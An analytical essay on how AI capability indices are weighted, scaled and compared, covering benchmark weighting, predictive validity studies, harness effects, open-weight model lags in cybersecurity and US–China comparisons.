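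| | Weight in the index | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 52% | 66.6 | 68.4 | 71.8 | 73.5 |
| Coding | 37% | 71.7 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 78.2 |
| Legal | 8% | 23.3 | 29.6 | 29.9 | 25.6 |
| Tax | 3% | 20.7 | 24.3 | 44.5 | 32.1 |
| **GDP weights** | | 63.6 | 66.4 | 68.7 | 70.1 |
| **Equal weights** | | 45.6 | 49.3 | 55.2 | 52.3 |

From GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, the index rises by 2.8 points (4.4%) with GDP weights and by 3.8 points (8.3%) with equal weights. OpenAI's progress over this period therefore looks about a third faster with equal weights if we measure it in points, and nearly twice as fast if we measure it in percentages.

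For the two Anthropic models, the choice of weights even changes which one scores higher. The later one, Claude Fable 5.2, is 1.4 points ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with GDP weights and 2.9 points behind with equal weights. It is better at finance and coding but 12 points worse at tax, which counts for 3% of the GDP-weighted index and 25% of the equally weighted one. These models belong to different product lines, and the tax score comes from a single benchmark, so this isn't evidence that Anthropic's models are getting worse.

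GDP weights are easier to defend than equal weights, but Vals AI calls them a vast oversimplification. The weight for coding comes from the whole information sector, which also includes film studios and phone companies. The four sectors make up about 15% of GDP, so the rest of the economy, including health care and education, has a weight of zero.

The index also has the problem of new and disappearing goods. In May 2026 Vals AI removed its legal benchmark because it was saturated. Legal work had made up about 8% of the index, and its weight fell to zero until new benchmarks arrived in August. In September Vals AI switched to a much harder coding test, which lowered the scores. A chained index would avoid this false drop by comparing models on the old tests up to the switch and on the new ones after it. At least one model would have to take both sets of tests to link the two periods.

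### How units can reverse a ranking

The Vals benchmarks all use percentages, but other batteries mix different kinds of score. In Zhu's data, most benchmarks give a percentage, while GDPval, a test of office work, gives an Elo rating with no fixed maximum. Averaging the two can produce any ranking we like. The last two columns of this invented example differ only in whether we divide the Elo ratings by 10.

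| | Elo rating | Tasks solved | Average | Average with Elo divided by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1,500 | 40% | 770 | 95 |
| Model B | 1,480 | 55% | 767.5 | 101.5 |

Model A wins the first comparison and Model B wins the second. The size of an Elo point is a convention, so neither average is more correct. An economist can switch from kilograms to pounds without this problem because the price per unit also changes, which cancels the effect. Benchmarks have no prices, so analysts often rescale every benchmark to the same spread instead. But the spread depends on which models they include, so adding a few weak models can change the weights.

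### Weighting AI tasks by economic value

Several groups have tried to include economic value in measures of AI. Artificial Analysis' *Economics Index* bases its weights on how often each capability appears in a US catalogue of occupational tasks, though frequent tasks aren't always valuable. *The Iceberg Index* (2025) measures the wage value of the skills that AI systems can perform in each occupation. However, it counts a skill as automatable if language models have suitable tools for it, which is a much lower standard than doing the job well.

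Others choose economically valuable tasks instead of weighting existing benchmarks. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) compares three such tests. GDPval covers 44 occupations from the nine industries that contribute most to US GDP. APEX-Agents covers investment banking, consulting and corporate law. The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 freelance projects, such as animations and floor plans. In February 2026, the top scores were 74%, 30% and 4% respectively. Brand and Burnham conclude that each test covers only a narrow part of the work it is meant to represent. "Economically valuable work" evidently doesn't specify a single set of tasks, so it doesn't specify a single growth rate either.

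*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to what economists do, because every project in it has a price that a professional reported. It uses these prices to calculate "dollars earned", the total value of the projects an AI agent completes successfully. It also reports the automation rate, which counts every project equally. When the benchmark launched, the best agent, Manus, completed 2.5% of the projects. According to Scale AI, it earned $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%, so the projects it completed were cheaper on average than the rest.

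The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best automation rate rose in less than eight months to 15.8%, achieved by Claude Fable 5. This is a 6-fold increase, from 6 projects to 38. Earnings also rose 6-fold if those 38 projects were as cheap as the ones Manus completed, or 13-fold if they were of average value. Some of the increase comes from better software and larger budgets for the agents, which would affect both measures.

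Mazeika and colleagues also propose a true price index, which they call autoflation. It measures the percentage fall in the cost of completing all the projects when clients use the cheapest method that works for each one. Suppose people charge $100, $200 and $700 for three projects. If an AI agent can do the first for $10 but fails at the others, the total cost falls from $1,000 to $910, so autoflation is 9%.

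Because the set of projects is fixed, autoflation works like a Laspeyres price index and has the same bias. Diewert shows that such an index generally overstates rises in the cost of living, because it ignores that people can buy more of whatever becomes cheaper. When prices fall, it therefore understates the benefit. A bakery that would never pay $700 for an animated advert might order several at $10 each, but autoflation counts only the adverts that clients bought at the old price.

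## What does the single number predict, and what does it leave out?

Benchmarks have no market prices, so there is no neutral way to weight them. But an index can be useful if it predicts how models will do on tasks outside the index. Psychologists call this predictive validity. For example, a university may not know exactly what its entrance exam measures, but it can check whether students who scored higher on the exam get better degrees.

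### Predicting hidden scores

Researchers can similarly test an AI index by hiding some of a model's scores, predicting them from the rest, and comparing the predictions with the real scores. Suppose an index predicts scores of 60%, 70% and 50% on three hidden benchmarks, and the real scores are 66%, 62% and 51%. The errors are 6, 8 and 1 points, an average of 5. If a method that rates each model on several abilities has an average error of 3 points, the extra abilities have reduced the average error by 2 points.

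The scores must be hidden because adding abilities always improves the fit to scores the analyst has already seen, even if the added abilities only capture noise. In a small test of this kind, Zhu's three factors predicted the hidden scores modestly better than a plain average did.

Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, ran a much larger study. They collected 65 models' answers to the same 109,564 questions, from 163 tasks, in a dataset called WILD. In each of 20 rounds, they treated ten models as new and used the other 55 to estimate the difficulty of every question. They then used a few of each new model's answers to predict its scores on tasks where they had seen none of its answers.

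They compared two versions of item response theory. One gives each model a single ability, like the ECI. The other gives it a general ability and two more specific ones:

chance of a correct answer = S(slope × (general ability + weighted sum of specific abilities − difficulty))

S is again an S-shaped curve, and each question has its own weights, slope and difficulty.

The method also chooses which question to look at next. When ability is a single number, the information from a question is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the model's chance of answering correctly. This product is 0.25 when p is 50% and about 0.05 when p is 95%, so one question at 50% gives about as much information as five at 95% with the same slope.

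With three abilities, 16 questions were enough to predict scores on 112 unseen tasks with an average error below 7 percentage points, and 128 questions reduced the error to below 6 points. Some error is unavoidable because Krumdick and colleagues checked each prediction against a sample of 128 answers. If a model's true score were 70%, its score on a sample of that size would typically differ by about 3 points through chance.

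### How much do extra abilities help?

On unseen tasks, the two versions did about equally well after 16 questions, but after 128, the version with three abilities had a smaller error on every task. Krumdick and colleagues plot this advantage but don't give its average size. They give exact errors for an easier problem, predicting a model's score on a benchmark from a few of that benchmark's questions.

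| Questions used | Average error with one ability | Average error with three abilities |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.93 points | 8.53 points |
| 16 | 5.39 points | 5.46 points |
| 128 | 3.41 points | 3.38 points |

The largest gap in this table is 0.4 points, and after 128 questions both versions are close to the unavoidable error. A single number therefore loses very little accuracy when all the questions come from one benchmark. It loses more on unseen tasks, especially for unusual models. The hardest model to predict was Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics, and including the extra abilities greatly reduced its prediction error.

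An error of 6 ECI points is small compared with a year of progress, which is 14 points. A 14-point gain would raise a model's score from 50% to 75% on a benchmark with WeirdML's slope, or to 95% on one with ARC-AGI's. But 6 points is often more than the difference between two competing models. An index can therefore predict broad progress well and still be a poor guide to which current model is best for a particular task.

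The study's main analysis leaves out reasoning models, although a small check with Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed no significant loss of accuracy. Most of the tasks are short and have clear answers, so the results may not apply to agents that work for hours. The "unseen" tasks were unseen only for the ten new models, since the other 55 had already answered the questions. The method can't predict scores on a task that no model has tried.

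### Rating the questions

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) get around this limit by rating what each question demands. Their method, ADeLe, has 18 scales, including attention, logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science and understanding other minds. GPT-4o follows written instructions to rate each question on every scale from 0 to 5 or above. For example, a puzzle about a character's false belief might get a 4 for understanding other minds and a 0 for quantitative reasoning.

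According to the version published in *Nature* in 2026, each step up in level should cut the share of people who can answer a question to about a tenth, so roughly one person in a thousand could answer a level-4 question. The researchers haven't yet calibrated this rule of thumb on people, but GPT-4o's ratings agreed closely with those of five human raters.

A model's ability on each scale is the level of demand at which it has a 50% chance of success. Suppose a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question has demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. We should expect the model to fail, because the question demands a 4 on the second scale and the model has a 2. If we compared only the averages, we would expect it to succeed, since its average ability is 2.25 and the average demand is 1.25.

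To predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, Zhou and colleagues trained a classifier on the 18 ratings and a measure of how hard each answer is to guess. They tested it on 15 models and 16,108 questions from 63 tasks, and scored it by AUROC. Given one random question that a model got right and one that it got wrong, AUROC is the probability that the classifier gave the first a higher chance of success. Random guessing scores 0.5, and perfect prediction scores 1.

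| Basis for the prediction | New questions from known tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings (ADeLe) | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| A language model trained on the question texts | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Numerical summaries of the words in the question | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| The model's average score | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The average score is no better than guessing at predicting which questions a model will get right, because it gives every question the same chance of success. The demand ratings have no advantage over the trained language model on familiar tasks, but they predict success better on new benchmarks.

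The ADeLe Team argues that one-dimensional measures, including the ECI and time horizons, predict and explain less than its 18 scales. The table doesn't establish this, because none of its baselines is a one-dimensional scale with a separate difficulty for each question. The WILD results suggest that such a baseline would be hard to beat on questions that other models have answered. Zhou and colleagues also found that six of their scales predict about as well as the full set. The stronger argument for ADeLe is that it can predict how a model will do on a new question before any model has attempted it, whereas the ECI needs test results to estimate a benchmark's difficulty.

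The predictions were worse on new benchmarks, especially for the strongest models. AUROC fell from 0.88 on familiar tasks to 0.83 on new benchmarks for GPT-4o, and from 0.85 to 0.71 for the reasoning model o1. Zhou and colleagues think this is partly because the collection has too few questions hard enough for such models. That is a problem for forecasting because growth rates usually track the strongest models, and those of late 2026 are far ahead of o1.

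### What can two equal scores hide?

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 both scored 53 on the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, but they differed in other ways.

| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index | 53 | 53 |
| Terminal-Bench v4.0 (working in a computer's command line) | 59% | 52% |
| Output per task, in tokens (pieces of text) | 27,000 | 78,000 |
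| Cost per task | $3.26 | $7.63 |

Fable 5.1 was 7 points weaker on command-line work, and $1,000 would have paid for about 307 tasks with Astra but only 131 with Fable. The index's growth rate also leaves out changes in cost. Astra scored 6 points higher than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but cost about 60% more per task at the highest effort setting. If a developer released a model with the same score at half the price, the index would show no progress.

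A single number can also hide how often a model invents an answer when it doesn't know the right one. Artificial Analysis found that this rate fell from 92% for Sol to 51% for Astra. Suppose two models with these rates each know the answers to 50 of 100 questions. The first would answer 46 of the other 50 wrongly and the second about 26, and both would admit they didn't know the rest. A benchmark that counts only correct answers would give both models 50%, although the second is much safer for tasks like looking up drug doses.

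A score also depends on the harness, the software that passes information between the model and the task. ARC Prize got scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for Astra on ARC-AGI-3 because it used different harnesses. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* launch page gives the higher score. The two results also come from different effort settings, but the gap remains when the settings match.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness that keeps earlier reasoning |
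|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |

With the standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The other harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. At maximum effort, the whole test cost about $17,000 with the other harness, compared with $26,000 with the standard one.

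Both scores are valid. The standard harness lets us compare models from different companies under the same conditions, while the other shows what Astra can do with the tools its developer built for it. But an index becomes misleading if it switches between them. If ARC-AGI-3 had the same slope as the original ARC-AGI, the rise from 62.7% to 98.6% would equal about 18 ECI points, or 15 months of progress at the current rate, without any change to the model.

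### How far behind are open-weight models in cybersecurity?

Anyone can download an open-weight model, and its developer can't withdraw it afterwards. A regulator who worries about cyberattacks may therefore want to know how long open models take to match the abilities of the best closed ones.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts the gap in general capability on 3 December 2026 at 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and 177 days for Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model. In October, Epoch AI estimated a gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity.

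Suppose a closed model released in January can break into a type of hospital computer system. A regulator would expect open-weight models to have that ability by April based on the general gap, but by July or August based on the cybersecurity gap. A regulator who used the general gap might rush hospitals into emergency repairs three or four months too soon. In a domain where open models are closer to the frontier than average, using the general gap would leave too little time.

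However, these two estimates exaggerate the difference between the domains. Epoch published its cybersecurity estimate a week before Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro, so the general figure includes a strong open model that the cybersecurity figure doesn't. A fairer comparison is with Epoch's own general estimate, an average gap of four months on the ECI since January 2026, which still leaves a difference of two or three months.

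Epoch also gives the average gap on the ECI as 8 points, which is about seven months of progress at 14 points a year. Both figures can be right because the frontier moves in jumps. Suppose the best closed model scores 150 in January and a new one scores 160 in May. An open model released in September scores 152. It is 8 points behind the leader, but only four months have passed since a closed model first scored that high. Regulators who compare domains need to check that both gaps were calculated the same way.

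The measured level of capability also depends on which benchmarks are used. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that Artificial Analysis scored the model at 55, above GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds that open models trail by 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but by 8 to 10 months on private ones. Open models may do better on public benchmarks because their developers have tuned them to those questions, or because the private benchmarks happen to test abilities in which they are weaker.

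Developers can also change the gap in one domain on purpose. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot reduced the model's ability to write working exploits (programs that take advantage of a security flaw) before releasing it. A general index with few cybersecurity tests would barely reflect this reduction.

Even a correct estimate of how far open models lag behind closed ones in cybersecurity doesn't show how dangerous open models already are. In an experiment described on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, the open-weight model GLM 5.3 took security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but hadn't yet reached users, and turned them into working attacks on six releases of the browser. A regulator needs to know about that ability however long ago the best closed models acquired it.

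### Do index gains show up at work?

The 6-point index gain from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra is a useful test of whether a higher index means better work, because Artificial Analysis gave both models several kinds of office task. For the two tests with Elo ratings, the table converts the rating difference into the share of comparisons Astra would be expected to win against Sol.

| Test | Result for Astra compared with Sol |
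|---|---|
| AutomationBench-AA (business workflows) | 69% against 60% |
| GDP.pdf (reasoning about professional documents) | 31% against 27% |
| AA-Briefcase (projects with thousands of files) | Expected to win 63% of comparisons |
| GDPval-AA v2 (tasks from 44 occupations) | Expected to win 44% of comparisons |

Three of the four tests moved in the same direction as the index, so the index carries some information about office work. But someone who chose Astra for the kind of work in GDPval would have got slightly worse results on average. Even within AA-Briefcase, Astra's analysis improved while its presentation got worse.

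These tests are still benchmarks, and a better score may not save a worker much time. Suppose a programmer spends 30% of the week writing code and the rest on meetings, planning and checking. An AI that makes the coding ten times faster saves 27% of the week. One that makes it a hundred times faster saves 29.7%, so the second tenfold improvement adds only 2.7 percentage points. Further large savings would require AI to take over some of the other work.

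Randomised trials measure the effect on workers directly. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they were allowed to use AI, although they believed it had made them faster. The trial tested the tools of early 2025 on software projects the developers already knew well, so it isn't evidence that the models of late 2026 slow people down.

A single trial also can't show whether gains on an index lead to gains at work. Researchers would have to repeat the trial with successive models, using similar workers and tasks, and compare the time saved with the rise in the index. Such trials get harder to run as AI improves. When METR ran a follow-up, the estimates pointed towards a speed-up, but many developers no longer wanted to do tasks without AI. Some declined to take part or didn't submit the tasks for which they most wanted AI's help, which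 probably made AI look less useful than it was.

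## When can growth rates be compared?

The table sorts common claims about AI progress by the weakest measurement scale that can support them: ordinal (order only), interval (equal steps) or ratio (equal steps and a true zero).

| Claim | Scale required | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "This model is better" | Ordinal | It uses only the ranking |
| "This lab reached that level five months later" | Ordinal | It compares dates |
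| "This release was a bigger leap" | Interval | It compares two differences in score |
| "Progress has sped up" | Interval | It compares two differences per year |
| "This model is twice as capable" | Ratio | It divides one score by another |
| "Capability grew by 9% this year" | Ratio | It divides a gain by a score |

### Why a lag doesn't depend on the scale

Suppose a leading lab reaches a new level of capability every January, and a rival reaches that level the following June. Two index makers rank the levels in the same order but give them different scores.

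| Leader reaches the level | Rival reaches it | Lag | Scale A | Scale B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | June 2023 | 5 months | 100 | 1 |
| January 2024 | June 2024 | 5 months | 110 | 2 |
| January 2025 | June 2025 | 5 months | 120 | 4 |
| January 2026 | June 2026 | 5 months | 130 | 8 |

The leader gains 10 points every year on scale A, so progress is steady, but on scale B it gains 1 point, then 2, then 4, so progress seems to accelerate. The lag behind the leader is five months on both scales.

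The same is true of any change of scale that keeps the order. Let f be a strictly increasing function that converts old scores to new ones. A lab has reached level L when its best score s is at least L, which happens exactly when f(s) is at least f(L). Each lab therefore reaches the level on the same date on both scales, so the time between the two labs' dates doesn't change. But an acceleration depends on whether f(120) − f(110) is larger than f(110) − f(100), and either difference can be larger, depending on f.

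Knowing the order of capability levels is also enough to compare how fast two labs moved between the same two levels. If the leader took 12 months to get from one level to the other and the rival took 9, the rival was faster on any scale, and its lag shrank by 3 months.

Comparing two periods is harder, because a rising frontier covers different capability levels in each. Epoch AI compares growth of 6 ECI points a year for non-reasoning models with 14 for reasoning models. The first trend line runs from about 123 to 136 and the second from about 137 to 162, so their scores don't overlap. If a point in the higher range represented only 43% (6/14) as much improvement as a point in the lower range, progress wouldn't have sped up.

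One part of that comparison depends only on which models scored higher. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6 in September 2024, and no model without reasoning scored higher until GPT-4.5, five and a half months later. Both scores are uncertain by a few points, but any rescaling that keeps the scores in the same order leaves the delay unchanged.

### Measuring a lag between releases

Two models rarely have the same score, so analysts need a rule for matching them. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 describes three rules, which match the lagging model to the next frontier model above it, the next one below it, or a smooth trend line. The table applies them to DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model released on 24 April 2026 that scores 149.2 on the ECI.

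| Point of comparison | ECI | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next frontier model above (GPT-5) | 150.0 | 7 August 2025 | 8.5 months |
| Next frontier model below (o3-pro) | 147.5 | 10 June 2025 | 10.5 months |
| Epoch AI's trend line | 149.2 | Mid-July 2025 | 9.2 months |

scaling01 prefers trend lines because the other two rules under- or overestimate the lag. But fitting a straight line brings back the assumption of equal steps. The two neighbouring models give limits that don't need it, since the frontier passed V4 Pro's level somewhere between their release dates on any scale.

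Errors in the scores affect the lag more than the choice of rule does. The 90% interval for V4 Pro's score runs from 147.5 to 151.2. The next frontier model above V4 Pro would be o3-pro if its score were at the bottom of that range, and Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, if it were at the top. The lag could therefore be anything from about 5 to 10.5 months.

### What schools learned from vertical scaling

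Schools have a similar problem when they measure how much pupils learn from year to year. A third grader's maths score isn't directly comparable with a fourth grader's because their tests differ in content and difficulty, as Briggs explains in *Vertical Scaling and Growth Using mirt*. Vertical scaling puts tests for different grades on one scale. In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, Lewis calls vertical scaling the closest human parallel to the ECI.

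Test makers often link two grades' tests by putting some of the same questions on both, and the choice of these questions can change the measured growth. In this invented example, the shared questions come from either third-grade or fourth-grade lessons.

| Source of the shared questions | Third graders | Fourth graders | Growth in the odds of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third-grade lessons | 60% | 80% | 2.7-fold |
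| Fourth-grade lessons | 20% | 60% | 6-fold |

On a logarithmic scale, the second set shows 1.8 times as much growth, mostly because fourth graders have just had those lessons. *Growth across Grades and Common Item Grade Alignment in Vertical Scaling* (Student, Briggs and Davis, 2025) reports a similar pattern in real tests. Questions from the upper grade tended to imply the most growth and were also more likely to make the two grades' scores incomparable. An AI index could have the same problem if it links old and new models through benchmarks that suit the new ones.

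A scale can change what it measures even when the tests have a strong general factor. *Vertical Scaling and No Child Left Behind* compares a vertical scale to a folding ruler whose looser hinges can suddenly bend. School achievement tests tend to have a very strong first factor, but the mix of abilities they require changes with the curriculum, so the scale can measure a slightly different combination of abilities in each grade.

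Measured growth also depends on the statistical method. Lewis notes that children's progress through school can seem to speed up or stall depending on how the analyst builds the scale, and that there is little evidence to decide which picture is right. Briggs and Weeks (2009), in *The Impact of Vertical Scaling Decisions on Growth Interpretations*, compared growth patterns under different scaling choices and suspected that few users of growth models knew how many such choices there were.

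Researchers still disagree about whether these scales have equal steps. *Test Scaling and Value Added* (2012) says that "some psychometricians" believe item response theory produces an interval scale. The Center for Assessment's *Student Growth Measures for Accountability* lists critiques going back to 1984 and several rebuttals, and argues that schools can measure growth without a vertical scale. According to *Measuring Growth With Vertical Scales*, the dominant approach to educational measurement provides no objective way to check whether the steps are equal.

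The ECI has much less data than a test of human ability can have. Lewis points out that such a test may have hundreds of questions, each answered by thousands of people, while the ECI has about 50 benchmarks and 200 models, and most models have been tested on fewer than half of the benchmarks.

### Conditions for a fair comparison

An index can still support comparisons between periods, developers or countries if it passes four checks.

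| Condition | Test |
|---|---|
| Both groups have mid-range scores on the same benchmarks | Refit the index using only shared benchmarks on which both groups score between, say, 10% and 90% |
| The benchmarks measure the same abilities in both groups | Estimate loadings and difficulties separately for each group and compare them |
| The domains move in parallel | Calculate the rate or lag for each domain |
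| The result doesn't depend on the weights or the link function | Repeat the calculation with other reasonable choices |

The first condition matters because item response theory can correct for an easy or hard test only if the test-taker gets some questions right and some wrong. Luck also matters more when a score is near either end. On a 100-question test, one lucky guess that raises a score from 1 to 2 doubles the odds of a right answer, the same change as going from 50 to 67.

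GPT-4 scored 1% on OTIS Mock AIME and GPT-5 scored 91%, so the benchmark is a poor way to compare them directly. Analysts have to compare them through models with scores in between, such as o1-mini at 47%, and each step adds some error.

The second condition is measurement invariance again, this time across countries or developers instead of generations. Truong and Koyejo (2025), in *AI Measurement Science*, recommend testing it one question at a time with differential item functioning, a method from educational testing. To compare countries, an analyst would compare how American and Chinese models with similar index scores perform on each question.

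The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested one such pair, giving DeepSeek V4 Pro an overall rating of 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini a rating of 749. The two models scored within 7 percentage points of each other on all eight benchmarks used to test both. One pair isn't enough to show that the benchmarks work the same way for both countries' models, but if one model had led by 30 points in maths and trailed by 30 in coding, that would have been a clear warning that they don't.

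The third condition often fails by a few months. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model from June 2026, performed like the six-month-old GPT-5.2 overall but like the four-month-old Claude Opus 4.6 in cybersecurity. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that the UK's AI Security Institute independently matched GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.6 on narrow cybersecurity tasks. A cybersecurity agency that relied on the overall lag would therefore underestimate how dangerous the model was.

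The fourth condition is easiest to meet when every domain changes in the same direction. If the yearly gain rises in every domain, every fixed set of weights shows an acceleration. If it rises in some domains and falls in others, the analyst can calculate which weights would reverse the result. Suppose progress in maths speeds up from 10 to 15 points a year while progress in office work slows from 4 to 3. The weighted average speeds up only if maths has more than a sixth of the weight. Readers can then judge whether any sensible weighting would give maths a sixth or less.

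Lags need these checks too. Stretching a finished scale can't change a lag, but changing the index's weights or refitting it with another link function can change which model ranks higher.

### A claim that passes: DeepSeek V4 Pro was eight months behind

In May 2026 CAISI reported that V4 Pro performed similarly to GPT-5, which had come out about eight months earlier. This claim depends only on how the models rank, so it is as reliable as the ranking.

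CAISI tested the models on the same benchmarks from five domains, weighted each domain equally, and set the same limits on computation. It chose the benchmarks before it saw the results. Two of the benchmarks weren't public, so their answers are unlikely to have leaked. One of them, PortBench, tests whether models can rewrite programs in another programming language.

All four models in CAISI's table scored between 90% and 100% on all three maths tests, so a fifth of the weight went to benchmarks that barely distinguished the models.

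The lag also differed between domains. V4 Pro roughly matched Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, on the two science benchmarks, but scored well below it on PortBench (44% against 60%) and on a cybersecurity benchmark (32% against 46%). The eight-month figure is therefore an average of shorter and longer lags.

The result holds up fairly well under other benchmark weightings. Epoch AI's index uses a different set of benchmarks and gives each its own slope, yet it also puts V4 Pro just below GPT-5. In cybersecurity alone, the UK institute placed V4 Pro between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which implies a lag of five to eight and a half months.

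Only DeepSeek's own results differ. On the benchmarks it selected, V4 Pro was about as capable as models only two months old. CAISI's figure is more credible because CAISI couldn't choose its tests based on their results. The claim is acceptable as a statement about one model's average performance, with a margin of a few months.

Another Chinese model, Kimi K2.6, came out four days before V4 Pro and scored higher on the ECI. It trailed the frontier by five months, measured against the next frontier model above it, so China was not necessarily eight months behind. Epoch AI puts the average Chinese lag since 2023 at 7 months, with a range of 4 to 14.

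CAISI's two reports also don't show that the lag shrank from eight months to six between V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. The main results in the second report include no tests of abstract reasoning, where V4 Pro had scored 46% and the leading American model 79%. Dropping a weak domain could by itself shorten the measured lag. The UK institute has better evidence of a narrowing. It found that open models trailed by 4 to 7 months in cybersecurity in 2026, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

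### A claim that fails: America was 2.7% ahead

The *AI Index Report 2026* compares the United States and China using Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. In March 2026, the top American model was rated 1,503 and the top Chinese model was rated 1,464. Stanford HAI describes the 39-point difference as a lead of 2.7% and concludes that the gap has "effectively closed".

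The ranking is valid, but the percentage isn't, because Arena's Elo-style ratings, like ECI scores, have no true zero. If Arena subtracted 1,000 from every rating, the new ratings would predict the same votes, but the American lead would become 8.4% (39/464).

Lewis points out that we can convert such ratings to a scale with a true zero, on which doubling a player's strength doubles its odds of winning. On that scale, the American model is 25% stronger (10^(39/400) = 1.25), so it should win about 56% of votes against the Chinese model. The 25% figure has a clear meaning, but it describes success at winning votes and doesn't mean the model is 25% more capable.

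How small a 39-point gap is depends on how fast ratings rise. The top American rating went from 1,405 in February 2025 to 1,503 in March 2026, or about 7.5 points a month. At that pace, the Chinese model was roughly five months behind. This conversion assumes points are worth the same throughout, so the date an American model first reached 1,464 would be better evidence.

Expected votes are also a better way to describe how a gap changes. The *AI Index Report* puts the lead of closed models over open ones at 15.2% in May 2023, falling to 0.5% in August 2024 and then rising to 3.4% in March 2026. Based on the ratings, the best closed model would have been expected to win 73%, 51% and 57% of votes against the best open one on those dates. These figures still depend on what Arena's voters like, and the report cites research suggesting that developers may partly adapt their models to the platform.

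### Other ways to report growth

A profile gives a separate rate for each domain, so a forecaster who cares about cybersecurity can use the cybersecurity rate. Profiles of lags have the further advantage that months are a common unit even when the domains' scores aren't comparable. However, each figure comes from fewer benchmarks and is less certain, and a domain without good benchmarks has no figure at all.

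A range of growth rates shows how much the rate depends on the weights. For example, Vals AI's index rose by 2.8 or 3.8 points between two OpenAI models, depending on the weights, so a summary could give both numbers. Someone still has to decide which weights are reasonable, and a very wide range may be of little use to a forecaster.

Researchers can avoid the need for an index by naming a task in advance and recording the date when a model first masters it. This method doesn't require a scale with equal steps, but the date depends on the pass mark. For example, in Epoch AI's results on OTIS Mock AIME, DeepSeek's lag varies greatly with the pass mark.

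| Pass mark | First model to reach it | First DeepSeek model to reach it | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | o1-mini, September 2024 | R1, January 2025 | 4.3 months |
| 50% | o1, December 2024 | R1, January 2025 | 1.1 months |
| 70% | o1, December 2024 | None by May 2025 | More than 5 months |

The lags differ because releases are infrequent and each can reach several pass marks at once. Many tasks with pass marks fixed in advance would give steadier results than a single task.

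Growth in natural units such as hours and money can be stated as a percentage or a doubling time, but these units measure something related to capability rather than capability itself. Lewis notes that time horizons, the length of task a model can complete, rose from about one hour to five in 2025 and 2026, while in METR's trials AI went from slowing programmers down to perhaps making them 20% faster. Time horizons are evidently a poor guide to how many hours a model saves.

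Lewis considers money the least bad measure. The price people will pay for a better model shows how much the improvement is worth to them, though not how much more capable the model is. Economic measures can still give different results. AI companies' revenue has grown roughly exponentially, while any effect on employment is hard to detect. Revenue can also fall when competition lowers prices, even if people use AI more.

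Many decisions don't require a growth rate for AI in general. Lewis suggests looking at security incidents, insurance premiums, newly discovered software flaws and tests of hacking ability to judge whether AI is a major cybersecurity risk. These indicators can conflict, but each measures something that a security agency or an insurer already has reason to care about.
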